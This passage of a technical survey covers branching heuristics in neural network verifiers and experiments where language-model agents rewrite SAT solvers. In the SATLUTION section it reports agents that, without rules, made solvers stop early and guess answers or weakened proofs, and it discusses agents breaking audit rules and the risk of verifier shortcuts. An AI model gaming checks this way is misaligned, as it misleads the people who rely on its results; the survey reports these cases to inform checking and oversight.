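Suppose a subtree has 21 cases, with 15 in a branch that scores 0.50 and 5 in a branch that scores 0.45. The bonuses raise the scores to about 0.63 and 0.67, so the verifier explores the second branch next.

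*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* uses the same scores in a verifier called Oliva. One version always follows the branch with the highest score, while the other sometimes picks a branch at random, less often as the search goes on. On 690 robustness problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds, the first version solved 539, and a baseline that explored cases in the order they arose solved 276.

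Nearly all of the improvement from order-leading exploration is on false properties. On true properties, Oliva took about as long as the baseline, because a proof requires the verifier to close every case, whatever the order. A better branching rule, by contrast, matters most for proofs. Oliva also solved far more problems than α,β-CROWN, which solved 307, but α,β-CROWN normally relies on a graphics processor for speed, and the test machine was listed with only an eight-core processor. The comparison with the baseline is more informative because both programs used the same bounds, branching rule and hardware.

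## Tests against the best hand-designed heuristics

Lu and Kumar's GNN beat BaBSR, and Swisa and Katz's agent narrowly beat the fixed rules in Marabou. But a learned rule is worth training only if it beats the best hand-designed rule, and hand-designed rules have improved since BaBSR. The main improvement is FSB, which tests a few promising splits before choosing one.

### How BaBSR scores a neuron

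Strong branching would compute two new bounds for every unstable neuron. BaBSR estimates the effect of all the splits from a single backward pass through the network, as De Palma and colleagues set out:

1. Starting at the output and moving back layer by layer, it computes a number λ for every neuron. This is roughly how much the network's output falls when the neuron's output rises by 1. Whenever the pass crosses an unstable ReLU, it multiplies by u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper edge.
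2. It works out how much each unstable neuron contributes to the current lower bound. If b is the neuron's bias, the contribution is −λb·u/(u − l) − max(λ, 0)·(−lu)/(u − l). The same neuron would contribute 0 if it were inactive and −λb if it were active.
3. The score is the estimated change in the bound when a split replaces the first contribution with one of the other two.
4. If even the highest score is below a threshold, BaBSR uses a backup score, max(λ, 0)·(−lu)/(u − l). The second factor is the largest gap between the triangle's upper edge and the real ReLU, which occurs at z = 0.

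In the two-neuron example from the first section, all biases are zero, so the score and the backup score are the same. To prove f ≤ 0, the verifier needs a lower bound on −f = ReLU(2x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2). Neuron 2 has λ = 1 and ranges from −2 to 1, so its score is 2/3. Neuron 1 has λ = −1, so its score is 0. BaBSR therefore splits neuron 2, as strong branching does, without trying either split. For the question about −0.5, neuron 1 scores 1 and neuron 2 scores 0, so BaBSR splits neuron 1, again matching strong branching.

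The estimate is exact for neuron 2, whose split improves the bound by 2/3 in both halves. For neuron 1, it misses a gain of 1/6 in one half. It can miss much more in larger networks because it ignores how a split changes the contributions of neurons in earlier layers.

### FSB: a shortlist, then a test

FSB, or filtered smart branching, uses scores like these only to draw up a shortlist.

1. **Filter.** In each layer, FSB takes the neuron with the highest score and the neuron with the highest backup score. Base has three layers of ReLUs, so the shortlist has at most six neurons.
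2. **Test.** For each neuron on the shortlist, FSB computes a lower bound for both halves of the split by fast bound propagation. It then picks the neuron whose worse half has the highest bound.

On Base, FSB needs at most 12 bound computations per decision, while strong branching could need 6,344. FSB is also stricter than Lu and Kumar's measure m_v. It scores a split by its worse half, so a split that settles one half and leaves the other unchanged counts as no improvement, while m_v gives it credit.

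De Palma and colleagues also changed the score in the filter by replacing a maximum in BaBSR's formula with a minimum. The printed formulas don't support their explanation that this favours splits that help in both halves. Take a neuron with λ = 1, b = 0.5 and a range from −0.5 to 1.5. It contributes −0.75 to the bound while unstable, 0 if inactive and −0.5 if active, so splitting it gains 0.75 in the inactive half and 0.25 in the active half. A score that favours balance should use the smaller gain. With the signs as printed, BaBSR's formula gives 0.25 and the new one gives 0.75. If the code follows the formulas, the new score works for some other reason.

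### FSB against the graph neural network

De Palma and colleagues tested FSB alongside BaBSR's rule and the retrained GNN, with the same bounds (Proximal), hardware and 100 properties per classifier for every rule. The table gives average time, average number of cases and timeouts at one hour. The first row uses the modified score without the test stage.

| Rule | Base: seconds / cases / timeouts | Wide: seconds / cases / timeouts | Deep: seconds / cases / timeouts |
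|---|---|---|---|
| Modified score only | 704 / 125,989 / 17% | 300 / 38,477 / 6% | 256 / 13,573 / 4% |
| GNN | 634 / 92,904 / 14% | 275 / 25,337 / 6% | 88 / 3,959 / 1% |
| FSB | 546 / 85,434 / 12% | 247 / 20,324 / 6% | 32 / 1,702 / 0% |

FSB was faster than the GNN on all three classifiers, by 14%, 10% and 63%, and it examined fewer cases on each. On Base, most of the time saved corresponds to only two fewer timeouts. The 10% on Wide understates FSB's advantage on solved properties, because both rules timed out on six properties and these account for most of both averages. On the properties each rule solved, FSB averaged about 33 seconds and the GNN about 62.

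The original baseline was weak, as the first row shows. With BaBSR's own score, the verifier took 524 seconds on Wide, with 11 timeouts. Changing one operation in the formula cut this to 300 seconds and six timeouts, close to the GNN's result. On Deep, the same change made the verifier slightly slower, which the test stage corrected. The slowdown occurred because the change led to more splits in early layers, and after each of those the verifier had to recompute the bounds of every later layer.

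So on these properties, a verifier could do at least as well as the GNN without any training. Lu and Kumar had argued for learning because strong branching is accurate but far too slow. Once computing bounds became fast, a verifier could do it for a handful of candidates and had less reason to predict the outcome.

The comparison is much weaker evidence about learned branching in general. It tested one GNN design, trained to imitate strong branching, on the three classifiers the GNN was developed for. When the GNN made a poor choice, the verifier fell back on BaBSR's rule, and a version that fell back on FSB might have done better. De Palma and colleagues also tested their full verifier on two larger classifiers, with 16,643 and 49,411 neurons, but without the GNN. A trained model could also help choose FSB's shortlist, since FSB never tests a good split that its first stage leaves out.

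### What faster bounds change

With BaBSR choosing the splits, the search on Base processed about five cases per second when Gurobi computed the bounds and about 206 when Proximal did. A better split that avoids 100 cases therefore saves 20 seconds with Gurobi and half a second with Proximal. Good splits still matter with Proximal, because a bad one near the top of the tree can add far more than 100 cases, but the verifier has to choose each one in much less time.

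Making the tree smaller can even increase the running time. De Palma and colleagues computed the bounds of the hidden neurons only once, at the start, instead of updating them after every split. On Wide, the average number of cases rose from 15,750 to 43,953, but the average time fell from 248 to 230 seconds.

Bounds need to be tight as well as fast to compute. With plain bound propagation, which is faster than Proximal but looser, the verifier timed out on 66% of the properties on Base, 84% on Wide and 53% on Deep. With Proximal and the same branching rule, it timed out on 20%, 10% and 3%.

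α,β-CROWN gets tight bounds from bound propagation by optimizing them. The α refers to the adjustable slopes of the relaxation's lower edges. The β refers to multipliers that bring the splits into the calculation. In the half where a neuron's z is at least 0, βz is also at least 0 for any β ≥ 0, so a lower bound on f − βz is a valid lower bound on f. The verifier raises the bound by adjusting all the α and β values with gradient steps, for many cases at once on a graphics processor.

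Splitting a neuron removes the whole triangle, but optimizing α already reduces the error from the triangle's lower side. Only a split, or a tighter range for the neuron, can lower the upper edge. A branching rule that ignores this may split neurons to remove error that the optimizer could have reduced.

### Splitting where the relaxation fails

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) adds a hand-designed rule based on this idea to α,β-CROWN. When the verifier fails to settle a case, it already has a linear lower bound on the network's output from bound propagation. This bound is lowest at the point where each input with a positive coefficient is at the lower end of its range and each input with a negative coefficient is at the upper end. If the real network violates the property at this point, the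 point is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise the point is a false alarm, and the rule looks for the neuron most responsible for it.

For each unstable neuron, the rule measures the gap between the triangle's upper edge and the true ReLU output at that point. It multiplies this gap by how strongly the neuron affects the bound. A neuron scores zero if the bound relies on its adjustable lower edge.

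In the paper's example, neuron A ranges from −2 to 18 and neuron B from −4 to 4, and both affect the output equally. At the false alarm, A's input is 8 and B's is 0. The gap between the upper edge and the ReLU is then 1 for A and 2 for B, so the new rule splits B even though A has the wider range. With zero biases, BaBSR would also split B, since its scores are 1.8 for A and 2 for B. If B's input at the false alarm were 3 instead, B's gap would be 0.5, and the new rule would split A while BaBSR would still split B.

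Lu and Kumar's GNN received similar information, because its features included each neuron's values in the relaxed solution. Li and colleagues turned that information into a fixed formula, which they compared with BaBSR and FSB but not with a trained rule. The table gives the average number of branches, then the mean and median time in seconds. The first three classifiers have the same names as Lu and Kumar's, and ConvBig classifies handwritten digits.

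| Classifier | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63,474 / 40.7 / 3.9 | 48,757 / 29.4 / 3.6 | 34,936 / 26.1 / 4.4 |
| Wide | 33,533 / 25.2 / 4.4 | 52,884 / 30.9 / 3.0 | 19,768 / 19.6 / 3.4 |
| Deep | 1,699 / 9.8 / 8.1 | 8 / 7.1 / 7.0 | 6 / 10.3 / 10.3 |
| ConvBig | 911 / 8.5 / 0.6 | 996 / 9.6 / 0.6 | 651 / 8.4 / 0.7 |

By mean time, the new rule beat BaBSR on two of the four classifiers and beat FSB on one. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four. By median time, the new rule was fastest on the three CIFAR-10 classifiers and tied with BaBSR on ConvBig. It seems faster on typical properties, while FSB does better on the few hard ones that dominate the means. The new rule's win over FSB on Deep is weak evidence that its splits are better. At least half of the Deep properties needed no branching with either rule, yet the median time with FSB was still about three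 seconds longer, so the difference probably comes from elsewhere in the program.

Li and colleagues got clearer results when they tested the idea behind the rule by running a version that counts gaps on both sides of the triangle. On properties that both versions solved, the two-sided version needed an average of 43,855 branches on Base, compared with 578 for the rule that counts only the upper side. The averages were 1,334 and 227 on Wide, and 976 and 9 on Deep. This is good evidence that a branching rule should account for what the optimizer can already fix. It also suggests that a GNN trained with one bounding method may learn the wrong priorities for another, which would explain why De Palma and colleagues had to retrain theirs.

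### Looking two splits ahead

FSB looks one split ahead. Davis and colleagues tested whether looking further helps. Their method, lookahead branching, tries a split on each shortlisted neuron, then uses a quick rule to choose a second split to try in each half. It scores the four resulting cases and combines the scores. FSB is the special case with one level of trial splits.

The formula for combining scores gives higher values to balanced splits. In Marabou, the score is ab/(a + b + 1), where a and b are the numbers of other neurons that become stable in each half. A split that stabilizes nine neurons in one half and one in the other scores about 0.8, while one that stabilizes five in each scores about 2.3. In α,β-CROWN, the score depends on the neurons' bounds instead.

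With 15 candidates, as in α,β-CROWN, each decision needs 30 trial cases at the first level and 60 at the second. Davis and colleagues therefore use lookahead only at the top of the tree, where each decision affects the most cases, and then return to the ordinary rule. Lookahead raised the solving time for one easy property in Marabou from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, but cut the time for one hard property from 538 to 66 seconds.

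The largest gain in Marabou was on the NAP benchmark, whose properties cover broad regions described by patterns of active and inactive neurons. Lookahead solved 47 of the 235 instances, 57% more than the 30 solved by BaBSR. The table shows that this result is unusual.

| Marabou benchmark | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP (235) | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
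| Networks in computer systems (120) | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| Digits, 20 × 20 (500) | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| Digits, 2 × 256 (500) | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| Digits, 4 × 256 (500) | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| Digits, 6 × 256 (500) | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

Over all six benchmarks, lookahead increased the total by 3% with BaBSR and by 2% with pseudo-impact. The 57% also depends on the depth setting, which is normally 5. When Davis and colleagues varied it on NAP, Marabou solved 36 problems at each of depths 1, 4, 6 and 8, and 45 at depth 10. There is no obvious reason why 5 should be so much better than 4 or 6, so 36 may be a fairer estimate, which is still 20% more than BaBSR solved.

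In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved 619 problems, compared with 617 for the FSB baseline, and mainly saved time. For properties that hold and needed branching, the paper lists speed-ups of 15% to 24%, but the average times in the same table imply 8% to 22%. A smaller gain than in Marabou is plausible because FSB already tests its candidates, while Marabou's rules rely on estimates alone.

Much of the saving came from the first decisions. On three of the classifiers, using lookahead for one round saved 73% to 89% as much time as using it for five. A learned rule might therefore be most useful at the top of the tree, where the solver would need to call a slow but accurate model only a few times. Swisa and Katz did not test their agent on these first splits.

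Davis and colleagues did not compare lookahead with learned rules, arguing that such rules are less directly comparable with general-purpose heuristics because they need offline training and are usually tied to the distribution of their training data. It is fair to count the training against learned rules, but a comparison is still possible, and De Palma and colleagues had already made one. Davis and colleagues suggest having a trained model draw up the shortlist and lookahead test it. A poor prediction would then do less damage, because lookahead could reject it as long as the shortlist also contained a good split.

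### What the winning verifiers use

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,566.9 points out of a possible 1,600. NeuralSAT came second with 1,430.2 and PyRAT third with 1,228.4. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won the track again in 2026.

Davis and colleagues describe FSB as the state-of-the-art branching rule in α,β-CROWN. The verifier also has GenBaB, a method for splitting neurons other than ReLUs. PyRAT splits inputs on small problems, with heuristics such as ReCIPH, and splits ReLUs on larger networks. CORA, which came fourth, splits inputs and neurons at the same time. NeuralSAT uses clause learning, but its description does not name a branching rule.

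None of the seven teams' descriptions for 2025 mentions a trained branching rule. The descriptions are short, so some tool may still have had one, but a team would probably have mentioned a trained component that contributed much to its result. The α,β-CROWN team instead highlighted a new way to discard parts of a case and tighten the bounds of hidden neurons. It reports that this more than halved total running time on networks that certify a controller's stability. That is a larger saving than lookahead achieved in the same verifier, though on different problems.

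The networks in the competition vary greatly in size, as these examples from 2025 show:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
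| VGGNet-16 photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs can vary, each within a small range. Some of the properties for VGGNet-16 let only one pixel change. The vision transformers are much smaller, yet the α,β-CROWN team had to make them shallow and narrow and replace one type of layer to keep verification feasible. Teams entered networks of these sizes, but that doesn't mean any tool solved every property on them.

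### Why a ranking cannot isolate the branching rule

α,β-CROWN and its competitors differ in nearly every component: how they compute bounds, look for counterexamples, use cuts and split cases. They also run on different hardware. In 2025, PyRAT ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT used one. If α,β-CROWN had the worst branching rule in the contest, its fast and tight bounds might still have won.

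A tool's score also depends on how many benchmarks it enters. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points gets 100, the others get scores in proportion to their points, and a tool that doesn't take part gets nothing. nnenum entered only 11 of the regular track's 16 benchmarks, so its sixth place partly reflects the kinds of network it supports. Small rule changes can also affect the ranking. nnenum and NNV swapped places when the organisers rescored the results with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ for counterexamples.

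Tools can also solve different problems, which a total doesn't show. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that in the 2022 contest's category for fully connected networks, nnenum and another verifier, PeregriNN, each solved many instances that the other did not. A tool that ranks low overall could still have an excellent branching rule for one kind of network.

The leading tools may lack trained branching rules because such rules are no better than FSB. Trained rules may also be better but too much trouble to maintain, since a contest with 16 different benchmarks could require retraining for many of them, and again after every change to the bounding method. Or perhaps no team with a competitive verifier has tried hard enough. The contest shows that a verifier can win without a trained branching rule. To test whether one would make the winner faster, researchers would have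 to put it inside α,β-CROWN and change nothing else, as De Palma and colleagues did in their own verifier. They would also need to exclude the test networks from the training set, include FSB in the comparison, and count the time spent on training.

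## Experiments and competitions with solver code written by language models

A trained network has to run during the search, and its running time can cancel out the benefit of its better decisions. A language model can instead write or rewrite a heuristic as ordinary code before solving starts. The finished solver never calls the model, so the model's size does not slow it down. The heavy computation happens during development, when the model proposes many versions of the code and a program measures how well each one performs on sample problems.

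Automated tuning also happens before solving, but a tuner can only adjust settings that programmers have already provided, such as how fast VSIDS scores shrink after a conflict. A language model can replace the scoring formula itself. Generated code can crash or return wrong answers, so this method needs stricter checks than tuning does.

### AutoSAT and AutoModSAT

*AutoSAT* (2026), first released as a preprint in 2024, treats generating a whole CDCL solver as impractical because modern solvers are too long and complex, so the language model rewrites only selected heuristics in a simplified solver. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) write in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* that AutoSAT and its successor AutoModSAT let the model change at most nine heuristics.

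AutoModSAT starts from a solver called ModSAT, which keeps seven heuristics in separate functions so that a change to one does not break the others. Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*, describe the search for each dataset:

1. A preliminary search picks out the functions worth changing.
2. The program varies the prompt to get more diverse proposals.
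3. One language-model agent writes a new function, a second evaluates it and a third repairs code that fails.
4. The solver runs on the dataset with the new function. If the best of a batch of versions beats the current solver, it replaces that solver, and the next round starts from there.

The model was DeepSeek-V3, with a budget of 50 requests for new heuristics per dataset. One function it wrote decides when to restart by comparing two running averages of the number of decision levels in each learned clause, one that reacts quickly and one that reacts slowly. If the slow average is 10 and the fast one is 13, recent clauses are much worse than usual and the solver restarts fully. If the fast average is 11, the solver undoes only part of its assignment, and if it is 9, the solver continues with little backtracking. The model adapted a known idea, since the solver Glucose already compared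 a recent average with a long-term one. Another function multiplies each increase in a variable's score by 1 + 0.1 × the decision level, which triples the increase at level 20. Sun and colleagues warn that such constants come directly from the model without clear justification.

The AutoModSAT experiments used 11 datasets of 20 to 88 formulas each. AutoModSAT's PAR-2 was over 40% lower than plain ModSAT's, 30% lower than tuned ModSAT's, and on average more than 30% lower than Kissat's and CaDiCaL's. The fairest comparison was with versions of Kissat and CaDiCaL that SMAC had tuned for each dataset, also with 50 tries. AutoModSAT had a lower PAR-2 than both on eight of the 11 datasets and solved at least as many formulas. However, 50 tries is a small number for a tuner that has to search dozens of settings, so more tuning might have narrowed the gap.

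On Zamkeller, a set of 80 generated puzzles, tuned Kissat won by a wide margin. Most of its gain came from switching off two simplification steps. AutoModSAT could not do this because neither step was among the seven functions it could edit. Even with both steps off, AutoModSAT remained far behind. The code that the model may edit therefore limits the result, just as the list of settings limits a tuner.

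*SolSearch* (2025) applied language-model edits to the SMT solver Z3 as well, and reports a preliminary improvement of 11% in PAR-2.

### SATLUTION

SATLUTION removes the restriction to a few functions. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, gave language-model agents the full source code of five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition and let them edit any of it. The agents ran on Claude models and repeated the following cycle:

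1. A planning agent studies the earlier results and proposes changes.
2. A coding agent edits the solver.
3. The program compiles the new version and runs it on 115 easy formulas to catch crashes and obvious errors.
4. It then runs the solver on a larger set of formulas with known answers. It checks every satisfying assignment against the formula and every "unsatisfiable" answer with a separate proof checker.
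5. A version that passes runs on all 400 problems from the 2024 competition, using a cluster of 800 machines, and the results go back to the planning agent.

Over 70 cycles, 11 versions crashed on some of the 400 problems, four failed the checks on answers or proofs, and nine were much slower. If these groups don't overlap, about a third of the cycles produced a version that was rejected. Written rules kept this share lower. In an earlier trial of 20 cycles without the initial rules, seven versions failed and eight became much slower. In such trials, some of the agents' edits made the solver stop early and guess that a formula was satisfiable, and others weakened the proofs.

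The feedback also influenced what the agents improved. When the main measure was the number of problems solved, they concentrated on unsatisfiable formulas. After cycle 33 they also received PAR-2 scores, and they shifted to solving satisfiable formulas faster. Yu and colleagues had withheld PAR-2 until then so that the agents would not look for tricks to improve the competition score.

The word "autonomous" in the title is only partly accurate. The researchers wrote the checks and the evaluation program. They found that the agents struggled without supervision, so people stepped in to fix wrong answers and memory errors. In the later stages, people also chose the higher-level strategies and the agents implemented them. Using the language model to write the code cost $1,938. Renting the 90,000 processor hours used for testing would cost about $9,000 to $13,500, roughly five to seven times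 as much. Neither figure includes the researchers' time.

Yu and colleagues then compared their best versions with the top two solvers from the 2025 competition on that year's 400 problems. The table gives how many each solved within 5,000 seconds. The official figures come from Codel and colleagues.

| Solver | Official result | Rerun by Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Three best SATLUTION versions | did not compete | 347, 345, 344 |
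| AE_kissat2025_MAB (first place) | 327 | 334 |
| Kissat-public (second place) | 321 | 331 |

The two competition solvers did better in the rerun than in the contest, which Yu and colleagues attribute to different hardware. SATLUTION's lead over the winner is therefore 13 problems, rather than the 20 suggested by comparing it with the official result. Choosing the three best versions by their 2025 results would slightly overstate SATLUTION's performance, but even the third solved ten more problems than the winner.

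This is good evidence that the improvements carried over to a new year's problems, but much weaker evidence that the agents invented better heuristics. Much of the early progress came from combining the different strengths of the five starting solvers, including a tool for breaking symmetries. Yu and colleagues did not measure how much each change contributed, because the changes were too entangled to test separately.

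### Who designed the 2025 winner?

Language models helped improve AE_kissat2025_MAB, one of the 2025 winners that SATLUTION beat, so Yu and colleagues are wrong to describe all of those winners as human-designed. In *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution*, the solver's developers, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), describe improving Kissat with several language models that work together. Green and colleagues cite this description from pages 15 to 17 of the *Proceedings of SAT Competition 2025* and also list the solver as one that language models improved. According to a copy of the description on a Chinese blog, DeepSeek-R1 analysed strategies, ChatGPT-4.5 generated new ones and Claude 3.7 wrote the code. In one passage, Yu and colleagues themselves call AE_kissat2025_MAB an "evolved solver".

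The language models mainly rewrote one function in an existing variant of Kissat, so calling the winner AI-designed would be an overstatement. That variant uses a multi-armed bandit to choose at restarts between two scoring rules for branching. People, mainly Armin Biere and colleagues, wrote the rest of the solver. In July 2026 the SAT Competition gave Biere an award for open-source solvers whose code, according to the University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals*, has formed the basis of many winners.

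The published rankings include no entry with the same variant and the original function, so we can't tell from them how much the rewritten function helped. The solver was stronger on satisfiable formulas, solving 173 to Kissat-public's 163. It solved four fewer unsatisfiable formulas than Kissat-public and missed the top three in that category, where another entry by the same team, with a different rewritten function, came third.

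SATLUTION's result is therefore partly a comparison between two solvers that language models had changed, one extensively and one slightly. The second-placed Kissat-public, which better represents conventional development, solved 16 fewer problems than SATLUTION.

### The 2026 competition

For 2026, SAT Competition created separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in every track. They follow the same technical rules as other solvers, and the best of each kind in each track receives an award, but entries flagged as AI-generated or AI-tuned cannot win the regular prizes. The regular main track prize went to satsuma-iter+kissat, which solved 276 problems. Because flagged entries were excluded, this result does not show that solvers written by language models have fallen behind. The 2025 count was 327, but the problems were different, so the drop does not mean that solvers became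 worse.

Green and colleagues report that a solver they assembled from more than a hundred AI-written programs won "the SAT track" in 2026. They probably mean the ranking on satisfiable formulas only, which the 2025 results mark with "SAT" after the track name, but they could mean one of the new AI categories. They cannot mean the main track as a whole, since they list satsuma-iter+kissat as that year's overall winner. Either way, a solver written by a language model took first place in part of the contest, but their report doesn't show how it would have ranked overall.

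### A separate solver for each family

Green and colleagues produced the programs behind that entry with a more radical method. They had a language model write a new solver from scratch for each family of formulas, meaning a group with the same origin, instead of improving one solver for all problems. They used 189 families from a public collection that SAT researchers have built up over 20 years. The agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, received 80% of each family's formulas and had up to two hours of working time and ten evaluations. The other 20% served as a hidden test. An average run took 1.5 hours and cost $37.

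A solver of this kind can work without CDCL. In one family of problems, the task is to decide whether a given number of rooks fit on a chessboard without attacking each other. The specialised solver detects the chessboard in the clauses, counts the rows and proves that there are too many rooks. A similar counting argument solves the pigeonhole formula, which is intractable for plain CDCL. Across all the families, only 16% of the solvers relied on CDCL alone, while 61% constructed answers or proofs directly from the structure of the problem. The agents took their techniques from the literature rather than inventing new algorithms.

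Green and colleagues compared each specialised solver with whichever of the last four competition winners did best on the family's training formulas. The time limit was 600 seconds. The table shows how many times lower the specialised solver's PAR-2 was on the hidden formulas, with and without the time for checking answers.

| | Without checking | With checking |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all families (geometric mean) | 12 times | 5 times |
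| Share of families with at least a 100-fold gain | 27% | 14% |
| One family, "purdom" | 917 times | 0.28 times |

The specialised solver was better on 121 of the 189 families. In the "purdom" family, the agent had found a quick way to produce proofs that take very long to check, so the specialised solver was ahead on solving time alone but behind once checking time was included.

Such large gains go beyond what a better branching rule could achieve, but they depend on having many similar problems. In simulations, writing a new solver was the best choice for most families only when there were more than 2,000 formulas to solve. The approach was also harder to use in practice than on isolated formulas. Green and colleagues put specialised solvers into simulations of five real systems, and the solvers beat the existing software in two of the five when proof-checking time was included. Some of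 the systems normally skip proofs, and others have solvers that use information that a plain SAT formula leaves out.

### Overfitting to benchmark families

Code may do well on its development problems because it exploits their peculiarities. AutoModSAT is designed for one family of problems at a time, and Sun and colleagues found that its heuristics worked on new formulas from the same family but transferred poorly to other families. That is acceptable for a company with a steady supply of similar problems, but not for a general solver. Chen and Li found that heuristics from a mixed training set can also increase PAR-2 on an unfamiliar family.

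SATLUTION faced a harder test because a new competition includes new families of problems. Of the 400 problems in 2025, 184 were new submissions, and the rest came from older collections. Under the SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, each main-track team must submit 20 formulas that no earlier contest has used, which helps keep solvers from specialising in known problems.

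Green and colleagues measured overfitting by comparing each solver's PAR-2 on training formulas with its PAR-2 on hidden ones. The median ratio was 1.01, compared with 1.00 for the competition winners, which had not trained on these formulas in the experiment. About 6% of the specialised versions did more than ten times worse on the hidden formulas, but nearly 5% did more than ten times better. This suggests that the large differences came more from chance in how the formulas were divided than from systematic overfitting.

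Many families are small, however, and the smallest has only two formulas. The worst failure was on a graph-colouring family of 11 formulas, one of which had its variables renamed and its clauses reordered. That formula was in the hidden set and was unlike any the agent had been given, and the specialised solver scored about 10,000 times worse than the baseline. Without that formula, the solver scored 14 times better than the baseline. A solver that depends on recognising a particular layout can lose all its advantage when someone changes the program that generates the formulas.

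A hidden set cannot rule out every kind of leak. The formulas had been public for years, so the language model may have been trained on them or on papers about them. Green and colleagues cut off the agents' internet access to keep them from finding the hidden formulas. They also audited every run and repeated seven that broke the rules.

### What proof checking catches

SAT is unusually well suited to generated code because a separate program can check every answer, so nobody has to trust the solver. In the competition, one wrong answer or certificate disqualifies a solver.

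One of Green and colleagues' solvers had an obscure bug. It read the formula in blocks of 64 kilobytes and dropped any minus sign that fell at the end of a block, turning "not x" into "x" and changing the formula. This happened only if a clause was long enough to fill an entire block, and ordinary tests would probably never have included one. The researchers found the bug when they ran each solver on the other families and the checker rejected an answer. The same test produced six other rejections, all mistaken, because a program that fills in missing details of a proof before the formally verified checker reads it had mishandled repeated literals. A fault at that stage can cause the checker to reject a correct answer, but the verified checker still protects against accepting a wrong one.

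Checking answers does not make a solver fast or prevent crashes, and it cannot detect memorised answers, because a stored assignment is as valid as one the solver has just found. That is why SATLUTION's rules forbid code written for individual problems, and why Green and colleagues forbade their agents to store training formulas.

The solver also has to write proofs, which can be harder than finding answers. *LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, 2026) describes an SMT solver that a language-model agent built without any human-written code. It handles formulas about equality and unspecified functions, a simpler setting than the arithmetic of neural networks. The solver was competitive on standard benchmarks, passed its correctness tests, and produced proofs for the proof assistant Lean. But the agent apparently could not make it produce complete proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas. Where a proof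 is missing, users have to rely on tests, which would probably have missed the dropped minus sign.

### Rewriting a neural network verifier

These experiments all concern SAT and SMT solvers, so they give no direct evidence about neural network verifiers, but a verifier's branching rule would be a natural target for the same method. De Palma and colleagues' change to BaBSR's formula showed that even a small edit to such a rule can have a large effect. A language model could propose dozens of edits, and a program could test each one on several kinds of network. The resulting rule would not need a graph neural network or the solution values that restrict Lu and Kumar's GNN to one bounding method.

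Green and colleagues list three conditions for their approach: varied problems, a measurable goal and answers that are quick to check. Verification meets the first two. Counterexamples are also quick to check, but most verifiers do not produce certificates for the properties they prove. Letting agents edit a whole verifier, as SATLUTION does with SAT solvers, would therefore be risky. An edit that counted a case as proved when its bound was slightly below zero would make the verifier faster and might never produce a visible error. SATLUTION's agents tried comparable shortcuts when they had no rules against them, but the proof checker could catch the resulting errors.

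Limiting the model to the branching rule avoids most of this danger, because if the bounds are valid, the verifier cannot prove a false property whichever neuron the rule chooses. The generated function would have to run in isolation, since a memory error in it could otherwise corrupt the bounds. It would also have to return only the index of a neuron, and the verifier would then confirm that this neuron is still unstable. The false properties in *SoundnessBench* could provide a further test, but only for the kinds of network it includes.

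## Extrapolation: could learned models make large networks verifiable?

Most of the learned heuristics in the experiments above worked on networks with a few thousand ReLUs. Large language models have billions of parameters. Some AI safety researchers still hope to prove properties of systems that size one day, because progress in AI should bring better heuristics, theorem provers and explanations of how a network works.

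### The case for using AI to verify AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee. The proposal has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the system's outputs, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may bound the probability of failure instead of ruling failure out.

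Such proofs take specialists a lot of time even for ordinary software. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to take over much of this work and get better at it as AI improves in general. They suggest training a prover only on mathematics and computer science and letting it act only through proof-checking software, so that it learns little about the outside world. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so nobody would have to trust the prover. This also answers the regress objection.

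The average computation per query, including training, should fall too, since over enough queries a learned heuristic saves more computation than its training used, as Swisa and Katz's agent did. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original proposal, adds that several AI systems could share one world model and one specification.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds this approach through a programme called Safeguarded AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that it dropped a plan to develop specialised AI for the purpose because general models had improved so fast that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) reports that the £18 million set aside for that plan went to tools for modelling and proof instead.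 The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, so for now it focuses more on verifying what AI systems produce than on verifying the systems themselves.

Ammann also proposes neural certificates, which are trained networks that serve as short proofs. Suppose x is a machine's distance from its target temperature, and its controller changes x to 0.8x at every step. The function V(x) = x² then falls to 0.64x² at each step, which proves that the machine approaches its target. For a neural controller, engineers can train a second network to serve as V. A verifier can then check that V falls throughout a region, which training alone doesn't guarantee. If the check fails, the engineers lose only time. This method works best when the controller has few inputs.

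### How many levels a better branching rule buys

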